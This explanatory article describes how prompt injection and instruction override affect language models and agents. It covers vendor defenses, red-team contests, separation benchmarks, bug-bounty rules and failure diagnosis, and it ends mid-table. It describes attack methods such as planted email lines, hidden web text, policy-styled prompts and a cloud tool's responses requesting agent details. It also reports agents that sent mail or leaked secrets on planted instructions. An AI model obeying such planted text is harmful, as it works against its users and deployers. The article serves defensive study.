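# Why every large language model vendor has to patch prompt injection and instruction override, and what a patch involves

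## How a model receives instructions, and what prompt injection and instruction override are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Vendors, the organisations that train and release these models, adapt them to answer questions and carry out tasks that people type in. Many products also give the model tools to open web pages, search a mailbox or run code. A model that acts through tools is called an agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in the model's input to make it do something that the person or organisation it works for did not ask for. The model may comply because it cannot reliably tell whose words it is processing.

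The weakness became public in 2022, and vendors are still patching it. A patch is any change meant to close a reported weakness: further training that alters the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), new wording in its prompts, a filter, or a change to the software around it. The fault a patch has to repair depends on how instructions reach the model.

### One sequence of tokens

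Software converts an entire chat into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, even though the screen shows an exchange between separate parties. The model computes from that sequence which token should come next. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the sequence's contents: the system's instructions, the user's questions, the earlier dialogue, any documents the software has retrieved, and the model's own reasoning.

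The layout is public for gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI released for others to run. These models use the Harmony response format, in which every message has a header that names its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool (OpenAI, 2025). One special token opens the message, another separates the header from the content, and another closes the message. The software writes the messages one after the other, then adds the opening of an assistant message, which the model completes.

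Suppose a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the developer has listed a weather service among the available tools. The model writes a call to the service and stops. The surrounding program runs the call, puts the result in a tool message, adds that message to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the full sequence. The temperature in Tokyo is now in the same sequence as the developer's instructions, and only the markers separate the two.

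Message formats differ between models. XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, part of the manual for a model-training toolkit, contrasts the conventional format, which has three roles (system, user and assistant), with that of gpt-oss, which adds a developer role. In OpenAI's format, the developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, the instructions that a business writes for its own product. In products without a developer role, the business usually puts those instructions in the system message.

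The markers are labels, and their only effect on the model comes from training. The format doesn't stop text in a tool message from influencing the next token, and it couldn't do so without making the tool useless, since the weather report has to influence the reply. Models also respond to other cues, such as style. Ye and colleagues found that text written in the style of a trusted role can pass for that role whatever its label.

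### Why models act on imperatives

After its first stage of training, a model continues whatever text it receives, and may well follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, the vendor trains the model further on examples of requests with good responses, until a helpful response becomes the likely continuation of a request. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave, describes this step as fine-tuning on inputs laid out as conversations in which the model plays the assistant.

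A vendor cannot simply teach the model to act on imperatives in the user's messages and treat all other text as inert, because useful documents, such as recipes, are also full of imperatives, and the model should follow some of them. An agent asked to summarise a tax form should report its instructions without starting to fill it in. But an agent asked to add a feature to a program should usually follow the README file, in which programmers explain how to build and test the code, and the AGENTS file, which they write for coding agents. Both files reach the model as tool output, and OpenAI names both in the *Model Spec* as cases where the user wants the agent to comply. Whether the model should act on a sentence therefore depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted done with it, rather than on its grammar.

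### An email to summarise

An office manager asks the assistant built into her mail program to summarise the latest message from a caterer. When the model starts on the summary, its input already contains text from four parties.

| Text in the sequence | Role | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| General rules of conduct | System | The vendor of the model |
| Keep summaries short; ask before sending mail | Developer | The company that makes the mail program |
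| The request for a summary | User | The office manager |
| The email | Tool | The caterer, or someone using the caterer's name |

The caterer asks in the email for the number of guests by Friday. Further down, the caterer asks any AI assistant that processes the message to recommend the dessert menu. Both requests are in the same tool message. A good summary includes the Friday deadline, because the manager needs to know about it, and does not recommend the desserts.

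The caterer cannot change the manager's request, the mail company's instructions or the model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker the same way, as someone who can alter only what the agent retrieves from outside. But the retrieved text stays in the sequence, so if the manager then asks for a reply to the caterer, the line about the desserts is still in the input when the model drafts it.

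### The instruction hierarchy

Vendors try to settle such conflicts by ranking instructions. This instruction hierarchy puts system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, then anything in a tool result. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Wallace and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024 with three levels, system, user and tool. OpenAI later added the developer level between system and user.

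The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction whenever it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, so users get what they ask for most of the time. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a conflict in which the developer has told a math tutor model to help without giving away answers, and a student asks for just the answer to a quadratic equation. The model should follow the developer's instruction and offer to start on the factoring.

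OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts tool output, file attachments and quoted text at the bottom of its ranking. They have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A higher-ranked party can give them authority, however, and a user who asks for a new feature in a program does this for the README file without mentioning it. The model then has to judge how far that authority extends. OpenAI wants it to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects. An AGENTS file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. A patch that taught a model to disregard every instruction in a tool result would therefore stop a coding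 agent from following project instructions that the user wants it to follow.

### Injection, override and jailbreak

The caterer's line about desserts is an *indirect prompt injection* because it is in material the model processes during a task, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. In a *direct* injection, the user types the text, and it usually harms the business whose instructions it overrides.

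*Instruction override* happens when lower-priority text displaces a higher-priority instruction, often by looking like configuration or policy. If the caterer had formatted his line as a settings notice from the mail company, and the assistant had then praised the desserts, the assistant would have followed the lowest-priority text instead of the developer's. Most injections are attempts at an override, and many fail. An override can also happen without an attacker, since people have ordinary reasons to write documents in the tone of official policy.

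A *jailbreak* is an attempt by the user to make a model produce what its rules forbid. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has objected to people using it for jailbreaks as well, including in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024). By his test, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. However, Pillar Security, an AI security company, points out that two widely used catalogues of threats, OWASP's list of risks for language models and MITRE's ATLAS, both class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. A user can also attempt a jailbreak by means of an injection, for example by forging a system message to obtain forbidden content.

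Patches have to treat jailbreaks and indirect injections differently because the two attacks call for different behaviour. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the task itself is harmful, so the model can refuse without failing anyone who has a legitimate claim on it. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent and still needs a legitimate task done. He et al. therefore check two things after a run, whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and whether it completed the user's. An agent that halts when it meets something suspicious does well on the first test but fails the second. If the office manager's assistant refused to summarise the caterer's email because of the dessert line, she would miss the Friday deadline. To help her, it has to ignore that line and still use the rest of the email.

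This is much harder to train than refusal, and it also affects how to interpret test results. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of test cases in which the model carries out the attacker's task, so an agent that abandoned every task would get the best possible score, zero.

### From a translation trick to agents

The company Preamble privately reported the prompt injection weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, its staff had found the problem while using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to classify text. The public learned of it in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples of asking GPT-3 to translate passages that contained a competing instruction. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the passage, even after Goodside added a warning to the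 prompt that the text might contain such tricks.

A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem and explained why it mattered in practice. Developers were building products by joining their own prompt to whatever a user typed and sending the result to GPT-3 as a single string. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of that input. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison wanted the same separation for language models, but a reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the instruction and the input as separate fields and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 he had concluded that such a separation was extremely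 difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

Until then, the attacker was generally the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone else. Companies had begun to connect models to search engines, mailboxes and documents, so an outsider could plant instructions where a model would later retrieve them, and so reach users the outsider had never met. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. In one case, text invisible to human visitors on a web page steered the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program, and warned that the danger would grow as models acted with more autonomy and less supervision.

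Products have moved from chatbots toward agents. A manipulated chatbot can mislead the person reading its answer, but a manipulated agent can also send emails, follow links or change files. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks as simple as adding a command to a Wikipedia article, which models would often follow without question. Better models resist these, and the most effective attacks now resemble the social engineering used on people, with plausible messages that fit the victim's ordinary business. Outside researchers reported one such attack to OpenAI in 2025. It looked like routine office correspondence about staffing, aimed to make ChatGPT pass on an employee's details, and worked half the time in testing.

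The text can also come from a legitimate company. In December 2026, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which customers use to manage rented computers and databases, was answering some ordinary queries with error responses addressed to AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the responses requested the computer's login name and network address, the agent's name and model, its task, and the instructions it was operating under, none of which the queries needed. Alibaba Cloud said the responses were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop delivering such measures as prompts. However, the developer could also trigger the response with a single request, which this explanation does not account for. He did not supply the requested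 information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

His checks suggested that the text came from the provider's own service, but he ran them on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. If he is right, the text arrived over a genuine connection from a company the customer was paying, in an error response, where an agent would normally look for advice on what to do next. Under the instruction hierarchy, it was still a tool result. The customer had asked for information about his cloud services and had not authorised the provider to give his agent new tasks.

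## Why the same weakness appears at every vendor

An agent would have received the same error responses from Alibaba Cloud's tool whichever company had built its model. Competing vendors use the same basic design for their models, train them on similar text to behave in the same way, and sell them in similar products. Each of these choices helps an outsider's instruction take effect, and a model would lose much of its usefulness if its vendor abandoned any of them.

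### No enforced boundary

Older software had similar trouble with instructions and data, and engineers dealt with it by building barriers that the machine enforces. A processor, for example, can mark a region of memory as data and then refuse to run anything stored there. Operating systems have included this protection for more than twenty years. Language models have no equivalent, as Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*

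To measure how far models keep the two apart anyway, they treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, a task *s* and some data *d*. They add a short question *x*, first to the task and then to the data, and compare the outputs:

separation = average difference between *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) and *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*)

A model that separates its inputs well answers the question when it is in the task and treats it as material when it is in the data, so the outputs differ. If a model joined the task and data into one string, it would give the same output both times and score zero.

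In practice, the researchers check the model's reply for a specific word. In one task, the model must judge whether a passage about a disappointing product launch is positive or negative, but the passage also contains a question about the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the question. The practical score is the share of questions the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, out of those it answers when they are in the task.

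Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 such tests on nine models, including some from Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's Gemma-2B. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 20.8%, which means it answered about four in five of the misplaced questions.

These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they were, because the researchers put the data in the user message, and vendors train models to do what users ask. When the researchers added a prompt that labelled the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the tests. Gemma-7B did not improve. All nine models are now old, but current models still have to learn from prompts and training to separate instructions from data, so how well they do it varies from one model to the next.

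### Training to follow instructions

Vendors want models to follow instructions in many parts of the input, not only in the system message. Zverev and colleagues give this as part of the reason models lack a principled separation between instructions and data.

The habit causes errors even when nobody is attacking. In one of their examples, a simulated email program built on Phi-3 was told to summarise messages and never to act on requests in them. Someone sent a colleague a friendly message about a team-building event and asked for a confirmation, and the model sent it.

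More capable models did not do better in these tests. GPT-4 separated instructions from data less well than the older GPT-3.5, and Gemma-7B did so less well than the smaller Gemma-2B. The researchers suggest that a larger model does two tasks in one reply because it can, while a smaller one manages only the main task, but they did not test this explanation. Some of the most capable models of 2026 do very well on newer tests, but a vendor still cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer.

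### Similar training text

Before instruction tuning, vendors train models on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web and published code. This text includes many configuration files, terms of service and staff policies, and what follows a rule usually conforms to it. For example, if a settings file turns on an option, the program's log shows that option in use. A model that has learned to continue such documents would tend to continue a new one in keeping with its rules, even if an outsider wrote it to look official.

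There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. Vendors seldom publish their training text, and a convincing test would require training two models that differ only in how much of this material they had seen. It is easier to show that the appearance of text affects how a model processes it, whatever the cause.

### Authority inferred from appearance

Ye and colleagues measured this inside four models, two from OpenAI and one each from Nvidia and Alibaba. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its reply. They trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. Because the wording was the same under every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

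The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as the user's words. The style of the passage had the same internal effect as the marker, and it outweighed the marker when the two conflicted.

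The same thing happened when Ye and colleagues marked text written by real users, from 200 conversations, as tool output, which is the disagreement that matters most for agents. The classifier still gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the model. The probability of its being tool output never exceeded 20%.

These readings also predicted what agents did. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a request to send out a private file, and the researchers varied only the text around the request. The agent complied 2% of the time when the request registered least strongly as the user's words, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. In a separate experiment, the researchers took text that imitated a model's reasoning and rewrote it in a neutral style, keeping its argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%,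 which is good evidence that the style was causing the compliance.

The later a passage comes in the input, the less it also registers as a system message, and inserting system markers did not change this. This may explain why other researchers had already found that models pay less attention to longer system messages. A business that keeps adding rules to its system message could therefore be weakening the later ones.

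The four models are mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on the largest commercial models, because their internals are private. Those models may represent roles more reliably, but Ye and colleagues doubt it, because human attackers still defeat models that score nearly perfectly on standard tests. They argue that vendors have mostly taught models to recognise known attacks, and that models still cannot reliably tell who is speaking.

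### Similar agents

Vendors also expose their models to outsiders in much the same ways. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode in which the model views pages, clicks and types as its user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists where such an agent may encounter a stranger's instructions: emails and their attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page.

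Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a browser extension that does similar work, and it describes the danger much as OpenAI does. It notes that a browser agent can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these actions.

This similarity makes attacks easier. If the same text works on several companies' agents, someone who plants an instruction on a public page does not need to know which agent will read it.

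### What happened when people attacked every vendor at once

In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer reported that a single prompt written to resemble a policy file could make models from all the major vendors break their own rules. From 8 March to 6 April, the AI security company Gray Swan had run a much larger test with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which members of the public competed to make agents misbehave.

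*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models from eight vendors: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. The models appeared under false names as agents with simulated tools, in 44 scenarios. In one, a medical assistant had to keep a patient's records from other people. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges decided which attacks succeeded, and government experts heard appeals.

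Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, in about 3% of attempts, and every model failed repeatedly. The organisers report 12.7% because they divide successes by sessions instead of attempts. On their measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%, so the agents were much more vulnerable to attacks in the material they were handling than to attacks from the user.

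The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt at each forbidden behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models failed on nearly all of them. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models were especially likely to work on others. These percentages overstate the danger from a typical attempt, because every attack had already beaten at least one model. But text written to defeat one company's model often defeated another's, which shows that vendors share particular weaknesses.

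We cannot tell from the transfer which shared cause is responsible, because the models had all of them in common. The transfer does count against the idea that vendors can wait for better models to remove the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve to match. Across all the models, the organisers found little consistent relation between ability and resistance.

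Gray Swan later held a contest on indirect injection alone, in which attackers also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's reply to its user. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks again succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Having to hide the attack made this contest harder, so its rates cannot be compared with those from 2025 to measure progress.

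### How far apart the vendors now are

By July 2026 the gap between the best and worst models had become very wide. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions of different rank. All three work at HiddenLayer, which sells protection against such attacks, but not all of their results are alarming.

The researchers wrote 2,323 scenarios that contain a conflict. In 499 of them, the user asks for something that the system message forbids. In the other 1,824, a tool result contains an instruction the user did not give. For instance, an agent might have to summarise an email that contains an instruction to reply in another language. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranked requirement. The researchers ran every scenario five times and gave equal weight to each category of requirement, so that a category with many scenarios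 could not dominate the score.

On average, models passed 84.6% of the conflicts between user and system message, and 69.6% of those between tool result and user. On 365 further scenarios without a conflict, they passed more than 96% in both settings. The failures therefore came mainly from the conflict itself and not from an inability to do the task. These are the results for eight of the models:

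| Model | Vendor | Passed when the user contradicts the system message | Passed when a tool result contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | OpenAI | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| GLM 5 | Z.ai | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 77.7% | 32.6% |
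| Qwen 3 235B | Alibaba | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Grok 4.20 is nearly as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at following the system message when a user contradicts it, but much worse at ignoring instructions in a tool result. A vendor that tested only conflicts with users would get a misleading impression of how its agents behave.

Models with downloadable weights passed an average of 55.5% of the conflicts with tool results, against 79.3% for closed models. But the type of release does not determine how a model performs. Google publishes the weights of Gemma 4 31B, which passed 93.0%, while Amazon does not publish those of Nova 2 Lite. Vendors that publish weights can evidently train models to resist attacks, at least ones like these.

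The averages also hide differences between kinds of instruction. Across all 32 configurations, when tool results conflicted with their instructions, models kept to limits on disclosing information 80.3% of the time, but to requirements on the form of their answer only 49.8% of the time. GLM 5 passed 90.8% of the disclosure conflicts and 38.0% of those about form. Vendors may have concentrated their training on disclosure because sending out a customer's details does more harm than answering in the wrong language. But an agent that changes its language because of an instruction in a tool result has still treated that instruction as if it came from its user.

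Claude Opus 4.6 earned its perfect score only against attacks that nobody revised after they failed. McCauley and colleagues generated the scenarios from templates, with four ways of presenting the planted instruction. In Gray Swan's second contest, where people could revise their attacks, the most robust model was the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5, and it still failed occasionally. Even so, these results are a clear change from April 2025, when HiddenLayer found that one piece of text worked against every major vendor's models.

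### Whether anyone can solve it completely

Although the rates can fall this far, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company added that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar view that month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He points out that SQL injection is now rare because databases can enforce the separation of commands from data. Models have no built-in distinction between the two, and training and labels only add one on top. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

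Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), saying that prevention is known to be "impossible in the general case", even as vendors get much better at blocking specific cases. He was commenting on results from Gray Swan's benchmark in which Anthropic's new model was well ahead of its competitors.

Only Schneier claims to know that a full solution is impossible, and in his post he cites a paper without setting out a proof. One reader objected that the paper is about jailbreaks and does not show that injection is unavoidable. Another argued from information theory that two parties with some shared knowledge can always hide a message from a third who lacks it. This limits filters, because an attacker may find wording that the model can interpret and the filter cannot, but it does not prove that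 the model must follow the hidden instruction.

Under the definition that Zverev and colleagues use, a model provably has zero separation if the program joins the task and the data without any marker. Moving a question from the end of the task to the start of the data then leaves the same string, so the model cannot tell the two cases apart, however well the vendor has trained it. This proof applies to the GPT-3 applications of 2022 that pasted a user's text straight after the developer's prompt, but not to a model with reserved markers, because there the two strings differ and training can make the responses differ too. Zverev and colleagues caution that experiments, including their own, can never prove separation impossible.

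A vendor can train a model on millions of examples of conflicting instructions and measure how often it fails, but neither step rules out a failure on text nobody has tried. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of attacks, their true success rate could still be slightly above 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers choose their text carefully and can try again, so a random sample would overstate how well the defence works.

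Other architectures might provide a guarantee that training cannot. The reader who disputed Schneier's paper made this point, and Zverev and colleagues also expect the real solution to require an architectural change. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes an architecture in which the model represents the same word differently depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data.

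A model with such a design could keep track of where each word came from, which would deal with the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. It would still have to decide how to use the words, since some data, such as a README file, contains instructions that the user wants followed. A false statement can also have the same effect as an instruction. If the caterer's email gave a stranger's bank account as his own, an assistant asked to pay the bill could send the money to the stranger without obeying any command in the email. Human employees fall for this even when they know that an email came from outside.

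So the word "impossible" is too strong for tasks in which outside text is only material to be processed, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. For those tasks, an enforced boundary could protect models roughly as it protected databases. For agents that must let outside text guide their actions, David C's pessimism seems justified. He describes the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. He advises businesses to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider whether a language model suits the job at all if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

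### How urgent it is

Security specialists treat prompt injection as the most serious problem that language models have. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, again put it first in its list for applications built on these models. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten based on the number of recorded incidents alone.

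OWASP says few clear cases reach the public databases because companies work hard to stop injections. This is plausible, but the figures would look the same if specialists worried too much. The ranking cannot show which explanation is right because it rests mainly on specialists' opinions. Incident data had a quarter of the weight, according to the security company ReversingLabs.

The next two entries are better supported. The disclosure of sensitive information is second, and specialists' fears about it largely match recorded incidents. Excessive agency is third, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record match most clearly, in OWASP's announcement (2026). An injection can do its damage through either one, and a company that discovers a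 leak may well report it without learning what text caused it. Some injections could therefore be recorded under another name, though nobody has shown how many.

The history of SQL injection is a reason not to wait for a larger count. David C notes that people described the attack in the 1990s and that it peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases that few had protected. Agents are spreading now, and a vendor whose agents read strangers' emails and can send money cannot treat injection as a minor fault, as it perhaps could if its model only answered questions.

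### Why each vendor has to do its own patching

Every vendor sells models that must follow instructions and read outsiders' text, and none has an enforced boundary between the two. To that extent they have the same problem, and they have begun to pay jointly for finding attacks that exploit it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped set up a recurring version of Gray Swan's contest, which ran several times in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Reflection, another AI company, is sponsoring a public bounty with its competitors for injections against working agents.

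A patch that works on one model may not work on another. McCauley and colleagues tested one of the simplest patches, a warning in the system message not to trust tool results. On average, models passed 63.4% of the conflict tests with no warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one, but results varied widely by model. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test even without a warning.

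The same paragraph of text thus greatly improved one vendor's model, was useless for another's and was unnecessary for a third's. A vendor has to test its own model to find out how often it fails, which instructions it fails on and which change helps, because these all depend on how the vendor trained it. Accordingly, after its second contest, Gray Swan gave each vendor the attacks on that vendor's own models and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes.

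## From a report to a released fix

To turn reported attacks on its model into a patch, a vendor follows much the same steps as for any other software. Engineers reproduce the problem, find the cause, judge how serious it is, decide what to change, release the change and watch for the problem to return. Most of these steps are harder with a language model. When an ordinary program mishandles a date, it usually does so every time, and a programmer can trace the error to a line of code and correct it. A model has no such line to correct, and the weights that made it follow a planted instruction also produce its good answers. Because the software normally picks each token partly at random, the model may also follow the instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

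### What vendors accept as a report

Some reports come from a vendor's own testers and others from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, reported a 540% rise in prompt injection findings in its 2025 figures, according to tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026).

In March, OpenAI (2026) published the rules for its Safety Bug Bounty. They cover attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those that yield dangerous biological information.

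Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, evidently pays for what a prompt injection does, such as sending a victim's email to an attacker, and wants researchers to report objectionable output through other channels. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections and jailbreaks were out of scope, but the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. Google had already explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it left out jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session and because it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same bug, which matters when only the first person to report a bug gets paid.

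As of December 2024, Microsoft's rules for its Copilot assistant required a reported flaw to be new to Microsoft, rated "Critical" or "Important", and reproducible on the latest patched version. Microsoft pays the most for critical injections that need no user action, according to Cyber Security News.

All three companies therefore pay for reports of indirect injections that do real damage, but they would probably pay nothing for one that only makes an agent reply in the wrong language.

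### Reproducing the failure

An engineer who tries a reported attack once and sees it fail has learned very little. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 22% chance of failing three times in a row, but less than a 1% chance of failing ten times in a row.

Measuring how often an attack succeeds takes more runs than showing that it can. Researchers who reported a data leak in xAI's Grok in June 2026 succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to Cyber Security News. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, which is too wide a range to determine whether the flaw would qualify under a rule like OpenAI's.

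The success rate also depends on the circumstances. When OpenAI reproduced the 2025 staffing email, the 50% success rate was for one request, in which the user asked for thorough research into the day's messages. A useful report therefore records the user's request, the model version, the system message and the available tools, and the engineers keep all of these fixed while they test. They need many runs again after the repair, because ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failed attacks in a row.

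### Finding the stage that failed

Even a well-measured failure does not reveal its own cause. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tried to locate the cause by reading what models wrote in their private reasoning before they answered. The two researchers, who work at Nvidia, divide the handling of a conflict into three stages:

- **Identification:** the model finds the instructions that matter for its reply.
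- **Resolution:** it works out which of them outrank the others.
- **Realisation:** it writes a reply, or makes a tool call, that follows the result.

They define the correct result as a set. If *I* contains every instruction in the input, the active set *A* is what remains after removing each instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one:

*A* = *I* − {*i* : some *j* in *I* outranks *i* and conflicts with it}

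The contents of *I* depend on the task. Suppose a company's system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and a stranger emails to ask for a release date. The stranger's question is only information if the user wants a summary of new mail, but if the user wants the model to reply, it becomes a request to disclose the date, which conflicts with the system message.

Kariyappa and Suh tested conflicts between a system message and a later user message, taken from the IHEval benchmark. They inserted zero, four or eight exchanges of harmless conversation between the two messages. Each length included 541 conflicts about the form of an answer, such as its word count, and 1,860 about safety, such as keeping a password secret. A program checked each reply. When a reply broke the higher-ranked instruction, a language model read the reasoning and recorded the first stage that had gone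 wrong.

Failures generally became more common as conversations grew longer, and their cause changed. On the conflicts about form, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at resolution when the messages were adjacent. When they were far apart, it increasingly failed at identification, meaning that it lost track of the system message. Google's Gemma 4 31B showed the same shift but failed much less often. On the safety conflicts, Qwen mostly ranked the instructions wrongly, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realisation. In one such failure, a model's reasoning stated that it must not reveal a secret code, but its answer included the code.

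These failures need different repairs, so a vendor that only counts them could spend weeks training the wrong skill. If a model ranks instructions correctly but then writes the wrong answer, more practice at ranking would do little, but a check on the draft might help.

Models can also recognise conflicts that they handle badly. In a small test, the system message told Gemma to answer only in English and the user asked for a reply in French. Gemma stuck to English 61.7% of the time after one exchange of other conversation and never after eight. But it was almost always right when asked directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction.

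Kariyappa and Suh used this ability for two repairs that need no training. In one, a second copy of the model checks the input for conflicts while the first is answering, and restarts the answer with a warning if it finds one. In the other, the model reviews its own draft and rewrites it if necessary. This review cut failures on the conflicts about form by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The input check increased the median wait on ordinary requests to Gemma by 17%, and the review increased it by 48%.

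Both repairs did worse in an adaptive test, in which the attacker sees the model's responses and revises the attack. In this test, the input check reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% and the review reduced them by 30%, while Claude improved only modestly. The input check had detected almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model usually failed despite the warning. The review's failures more often came from approving a bad draft.

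The diagnosis has limits as a guide to prompt injection. All the conflicts it covered were between a system message and a user message. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. Outsiders often cannot see that reasoning, so they could not sort GPT-5.3's failures by stage. OpenAI can read its models' reasoning, which gives its engineers an advantage over anyone who reports a flaw to them.

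### Judging how serious it is

The stage that failed is a poor guide to how much harm the failure can do. To assess that harm, OpenAI uses source and sink analysis, which it borrowed from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way for an outsider to influence the model, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes harmful when misdirected.

Suppose the office manager's mail program gains new abilities one at a time. The source stays the same, since anyone who knows her address can email her text that the model will read. The attacker's text could stay the same too.

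| What the assistant can do | Worst likely result of an injection | Rough severity |
|---|---|---|
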